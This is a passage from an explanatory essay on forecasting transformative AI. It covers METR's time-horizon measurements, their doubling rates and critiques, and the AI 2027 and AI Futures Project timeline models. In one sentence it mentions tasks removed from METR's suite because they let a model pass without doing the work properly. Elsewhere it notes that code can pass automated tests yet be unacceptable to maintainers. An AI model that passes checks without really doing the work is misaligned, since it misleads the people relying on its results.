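Neither method assumes that an AI must compute as much as a brain, though Kokotajlo used a brain to decide how big OmegaStar should be. He relies instead on the reader's sense of what huge systems could do, and Barnett and Besiroglu rely on a paper's length and a judge's skill. Their inputs are no better known than Cotra's, and errors in them change the estimate far more. Making Cotra's training examples ten times longer raises her requirement tenfold, while requiring a model to fool the judge over ten times as much text raises the Direct Approach's requirement three-million-fold. Barnett criticised Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the Direct Approach's requirement varies by 13 orders of magnitude across the range that Epoch AI's staff gave for the length of text alone, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

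The Direct Approach has the advantage that researchers can test it before transformative AI exists. They can time human judges, and Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute programs needed to match people. If the bound was too high by a similar factor in each game, a forecaster could use a better correction than 5/7. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so even a good result there wouldn't establish how much convincing text it takes to show that a model can do research.

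## How is the length of the tasks AI can finish measured?

The Direct Approach tries to infer a model's abilities from its loss. METR instead gives models tasks and checks whether they finish them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR pointed out that AI was clearly improving very fast in some sense, but that it was unclear what this meant for the real world, since models still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant. To make the results easier to interpret, METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it finishes half the time.

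### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They used 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a person takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
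| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing what it does |

METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. For the others, METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

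Each model then attempted every task about eight times. A program scored the attempts automatically, and METR converted the scores into passes and failures, with the pass mark set at roughly what a person achieves. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

**probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))**

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half.

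METR's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, was a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve and give a β of about 0.57, close to the average of roughly 0.6 in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
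|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent success is between a fifth and a sixth of its horizon at 50 per cent. This is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues studied, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have doubled at almost the same rate, every 207 and 204 days. That is a reasonable argument about the rate of growth, but a company that wants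 to use an AI's work without checking it also needs to know how long the 99 per cent horizon is.

### What the horizon describes

Time horizons always measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. The horizon also doesn't show how much compute the model's training used.

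A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

The 50 per cent figure is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing how long a task takes a person is therefore not enough to tell whether GPT-5 will complete it.

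### How fast the horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues tested models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times longer. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failed attempts, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two samples aren't directly comparable.

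METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let a model pass without doing the work properly.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
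| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't retest those models. Doubling every 197 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days about 17-fold.

Progress has been faster since 2023 on both suites, but the exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. Although the two suites share most of their tasks, the revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It lowered the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty.

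### The longest tasks

The estimates for recent models are much less certain than those for older ones.

| Model | Time horizon at 50 per cent success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
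| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra, who didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. The other rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected its measurements.

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the best models were failing too few tasks. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, about twice as many as before, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

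METR had already accepted that it needed a new suite of tasks, noting in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. The new results came out on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

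The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these times as estimates. A horizon of a week is therefore probably rougher than o3's two hours. The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

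### Whose time counts?

The people METR hired were good programmers but new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues used five real problems from one of METR's software projects to test how much this mattered. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the project. One error about a missing file took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes.

The models' results were about what the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. Five problems from one project are too few to establish the ratio,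 but they show that the difference can be large.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. People who fail a task would often have needed longer than those who succeed, so the task looks shorter than it is and a model that completes it looks weaker. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. When METR calculated its contractors' time horizon the way it does for a model, it got about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours a task. METR considers this figure too low, because its payments gave people a reason to guess or give up early and move on to another task.

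*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons in several ways to allow for these problems. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

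An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. For example, if METR's strongest programmers did the hardest tasks, METR would underestimate the length of long tasks relative to short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the published data and asked METR for more.

### Is a longer task always a harder one?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with length. Their version was more accurate than METR's at predicting results that were not used to fit it.

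They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

One likely reason is that the measured time includes more than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. A 15-minute task may therefore be little harder than a 5-minute one.

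The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so some of the growth in the horizon over those years probably exaggerates how much they improved. Models released since then are beyond the range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they suggest checking how length relates to difficulty whenever METR adds longer tasks. They also point out that 29 per cent of the task lengths are expert judgements rather than measurements.

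Using a different set of tasks can also change the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates of how long an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code would need. They were especially low for the easiest problems, which made the early models look worse and the growth look faster.

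### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program checks the answer, nobody else is involved, the situation changes only when the model acts, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

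That result supports using the horizon as a measure of progress, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically. For the five problems from METR's own project, maintainers instead judged the solutions as they would a colleague's. They gave at least 0.75 out of 1 to code they could accept and less to code that needed changes first. METR split one problem in two, making six tasks. The best of the three models tested, o1, averaged more than 0.8 on two of them and zero on the other four. METR says its later work also found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

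Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it, because tests check only what somebody thought to write down. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, so models should improve fastest on these tasks.

METR included some tasks that require judgement in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. Epoch AI got a similar result with work from its office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two with the highest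 scores on Epoch AI's index of ability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. He estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon for the same models would be 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes, and 41 times longer than Google's of about 9 minutes.

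The comparison is indirect, because Naam derived the METR figures from Epoch AI's index of ability, not from METR's own measurements. Some of the employees' requests may also be impossible. If more than a fifth of requests of every length were impossible, no model could have an 80 per cent horizon. And if OpenAI's figures use the working time of employees who know the code, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18. Together with messier work, that might explain most of the gap.

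It wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. METR defends its use of tidy tasks by arguing that models improve on messy ones at a similar rate. Four months of data from one company can't refute that, but a longer record of this kind could.

### Fields other than software

METR has also estimated horizons in other fields, using benchmarks where the time humans take on the tasks is known or has been estimated. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

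METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. For GPT-5's curve above, the factor is about 1.8. The rule is sensible because a horizon means little where length doesn't predict success, but it also means that the similar trends come only from fields in which the method works. Where only a benchmark's overall score was available, METR couldn't estimate the slope of the curve, so it assumed the average slope from its software tasks.

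Many people read more into the chart than this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of social media posts that use the chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could automate every job. It gives three reasons: the horizon reflects what a newcomer can do, the tasks are mostly about software, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

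## Can the trend in task length be turned into a date?

To get a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to choose a finishing line, the length of task at which AI would count as transformative. The rest is arithmetic:

**date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)**

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the target task length divided by the current one. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour at 50 per cent success. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, METR's rate for 2019 to 2025, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2029, after 4.3 years. If each takes four months, close to the rate since 2024, it would reach a month in the summer of 2027, after 2.5 years.

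The AI Futures Project has built two detailed forecasts on this trend. It admits that straight lines can't settle everything, but thinks "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

### Which length of task?

The table starts from the same one-hour horizon and changes only the target.

| Target | Hours of work | Doublings | Years at 7 months each | Years at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
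| A working day | 8 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| A working week | 40 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| A working month | 167 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| A working year | 2,000 | 11 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,200 working years | 2.4 million | 21.2 | 12.4 | 7.1 |

Kwa and colleagues point out that distant forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on constant errors in the horizon. For example, if METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have, the date moves by only one doubling time. But forecasters disagree about the target horizon by factors of thousands, which moves the date by years at either doubling rate.

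METR's tasks are mostly software work, while the definition of transformative AI concerns the whole economy, so it isn't obvious that any target task length should mark its arrival. Forecasters usually connect the two through AI research, as Cotra did in 2022. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. They also wrote that AGI would have an infinite horizon, meaning that no task would be too long for it, but this doesn't help in choosing a target because a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

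### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

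The supporting model, in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5 per cent of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI would not have to decide which experiments were worth doing.

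The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months.

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic chose very different task lengths as the threshold. Lifland thought AI that could do six-month tasks in a real company would probably be enough. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks, because they come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were neither the best experts nor familiar with the code. His 80 per cent range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. He noted that METR's own method gave its contractors a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached ten years.

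They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to steady doubling, 45 per cent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to growth that slows. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10. They argued that a person needs few new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, but more to go from one day to two. In the accelerating case, n doublings take:

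**time = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1**

| Target | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with steady doubling | Time with accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

With steady doubling, the choice of target makes a difference of more than two years. With acceleration, it makes a difference of eight months.

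The full model then adds about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI in-house than they have released. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI starts to help with research, even in the cases labelled steady.

Lifland trusted the other method more. It starts from a guess at when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds time for whatever those tasks leave out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that took part, added much more time than Lifland did. For example, it allowed eighteen months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, while Lifland allowed six.

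| Median date for a superhuman coder (80 per cent range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Task length, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| RE-Bench plus gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| RE-Bench plus gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
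| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch sets its overall date for superhuman coders about a year later than the date it gets from the model, because governments might intervene and leading companies might stumble or prioritize other work.

Lifland's revision in May moved the task-length forecast 18 months later. Most of the change came from assuming that each software improvement is harder to find than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a programming error. In their example, at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, AI's help should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times faster, but the code made it 3.06 times faster. The error had put the median about nine months too early.

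### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. Lifland and Jurkovic had described their accelerating curve only in words, so titotal wrote out the equation:

**H = H₀ × (1 − αt / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))**

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, T₀ is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, this happens after 45 months, around December 2028.

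Neither the starting horizon nor the target affects that date. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because the simulations without built-in acceleration have no such deadline, so titotal's objection applies to a little under half of the model.

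Lifland replied to this test that the chance of acceleration should depend on the starting horizon, so somebody who starts from a horizon of nanoseconds should think acceleration much less likely. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a probability that nobody has measured.

METR's graph had 11 models on it, which was not enough to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to the data almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fixed α, one of the inputs that mattered most, at 10 per cent in every simulation, until Lifland gave it a range in the May revision.

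Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI was progressing about two thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent. Lifland also confirmed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland agreed to correct several mistakes and offered titotal $500 for finding them. He disagreed that the model should leave out everything for which there was little data, because he thought forecasters have to estimate such things by judgement. He still considered theirs the least bad model available. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said that without built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end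 of 2027 would fall but remain above 10 per cent. In his revised models, the chance was roughly 25 to 40 per cent.

The reply supports 2027 as a serious possibility better than it supports any particular median. Even if growth must accelerate eventually, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. titotal also had reason to doubt that it would help AI soon, because an amateur can do a one-week job by following tutorials, but a one-year job takes somebody with years of experience, and models have far fewer examples of such work to learn from.

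### From task length back to a training requirement

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier forecast. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as an "automated coder", able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The fitted curve gives the effective compute needed to reach that horizon. The model then calculates when a developer will have that much compute, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

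This method estimates a training requirement, as Cotra did, but from test results instead of the brain. AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence than biology, and anyone can check each year whether ability is growing as forecast. Cotra knew how much compute the largest training runs used, but she had no comparable measure of how far the resulting models still had to go. The training requirement is still a guess, though, because it depends on which horizon the forecaster chooses.

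With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031. The accelerating version of the old task-length model had put it in January 2027. The project divided the five years between these causes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how the horizon grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
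| Software research needs computers for experiments as well as people | 1 year |

Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model, and little of it from new evidence about AI.

Lifland's overall median for an automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2085. The model's result was late 2030, but he moved his median later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. When he replaced accelerating growth with steady growth and left his other inputs alone, the model's date moved five years later, to 2034. Steady growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

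By April 2026 both forecasters had moved their dates earlier, Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). New measurements led them to lower their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut his target task length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, without any test of what the target should be.

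Lifland's target was 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, he calculated that if Kokotajlo used it too, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the date would move 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, a target 125 times longer would take another 31 months. The model's date moves less than that mainly because the model assumes that progress will be accelerating by then, which was the assumption titotal had attacked.

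The next revision, in August 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier. In it, AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters preferred, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

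Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The same kind of formula then gives:

**5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months**

That would be around May 2028. The full model allows progress to speed up. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted the model's result for Kokotajlo's uplift method as October 2027, with an 80 per cent range from November 2026 to May 2031.

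The threshold for an automated coder is clearer when measured by uplift than by task length, but the current level of uplift is much less certain. Kokotajlo's evidence ranged from 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the lower figure puts an automated coder 44 months away and the higher one puts it 13 months away.

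All three methods gave similar dates, which the project team found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They wrote that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might have been subconsciously biased. The two main forecasters also disagreed with each other, and when a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their dates were not converging, Lifland accepted that this was somewhat concerning.

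### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

Developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the rate that accompanied the rise in task length. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research compute with the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. Both rose exponentially at a roughly steady rate. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and compute spent on experiments helps to improve algorithms. A slowdown in compute therefore holds back algorithms as well as training runs, which leads to a simple rule:

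**growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute**

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The paper applies the rule to a projection in which the growth of OpenAI's compute slows around 2028.

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 suggest how large a slowdown might be. The computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. But that growth came largely from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects it to slow too.

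Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months while training compute grows fivefold a year, and compute growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year. Under the rule, the doubling time rises to 6.3 months. The horizon then takes 36 months instead of 20 to grow from one-week tasks to one-year tasks.

But recent history doesn't fit the rule well. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, while growth in chip sales has slowed. The relatively small training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models also count against the rule. Two quantities that rise exponentially will always look proportional on a graph, whether or not one causes the other.

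A change in how developers use compute more likely explains the faster growth. Astral Codex Ten links the speed-up around 2024 to models that do more computation while answering. Kokotajlo credits the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and expected growth to fall back towards its older rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. Kwa and colleagues had warned in 2025 that training models to act over many steps might give a one-time boost. They thought limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat, but that developers would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

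### How the 2025 extrapolations have done

METR's later measurements provide a check on the simple extrapolations. The table starts from a task length of one hour in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling predicts | Four-month doubling predicts | METR's estimate (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes (2 to 8 hours) |
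| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes (2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 hours 35 minutes | 27 hours | About a working week |

The faster trend fits much better. For each of the first three models, the four-month prediction is inside the confidence interval and the seven-month prediction is below it. Growth from one hour to a 40-hour week in 19 months means a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also the rate METR reported in November 2026. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is rough, but even if the true figure were 20 hours, the doubling time would be only 4.4 months.

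Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown was more likely than not in the next year or two. No slowdown had appeared in METR's results by November 2026, though half of that period remains.

The more elaborate forecasts have a mixed record. By December 2025, horizons at 80 per cent success had grown more slowly than the *AI 2027* model's median inputs implied. That alone delayed Lifland's date by about seven months. The first version of his task-length forecast gave 2026 as the single most likely year for a superhuman coder, but the year is almost over and none has arrived. In August, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

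These measurements still can't settle whether the trend is accelerating. If the accelerating curve from *AI 2027* starts in February 2025, it predicts 5.2 doublings by September 2026, while steady doubling every 3.6 months predicts 5.3. But by then the doubling time on the accelerating curve has fallen to 2.6 months, so the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 12 months, by late summer 2027. With steady doubling, that would take about 20 months, until spring 2028.
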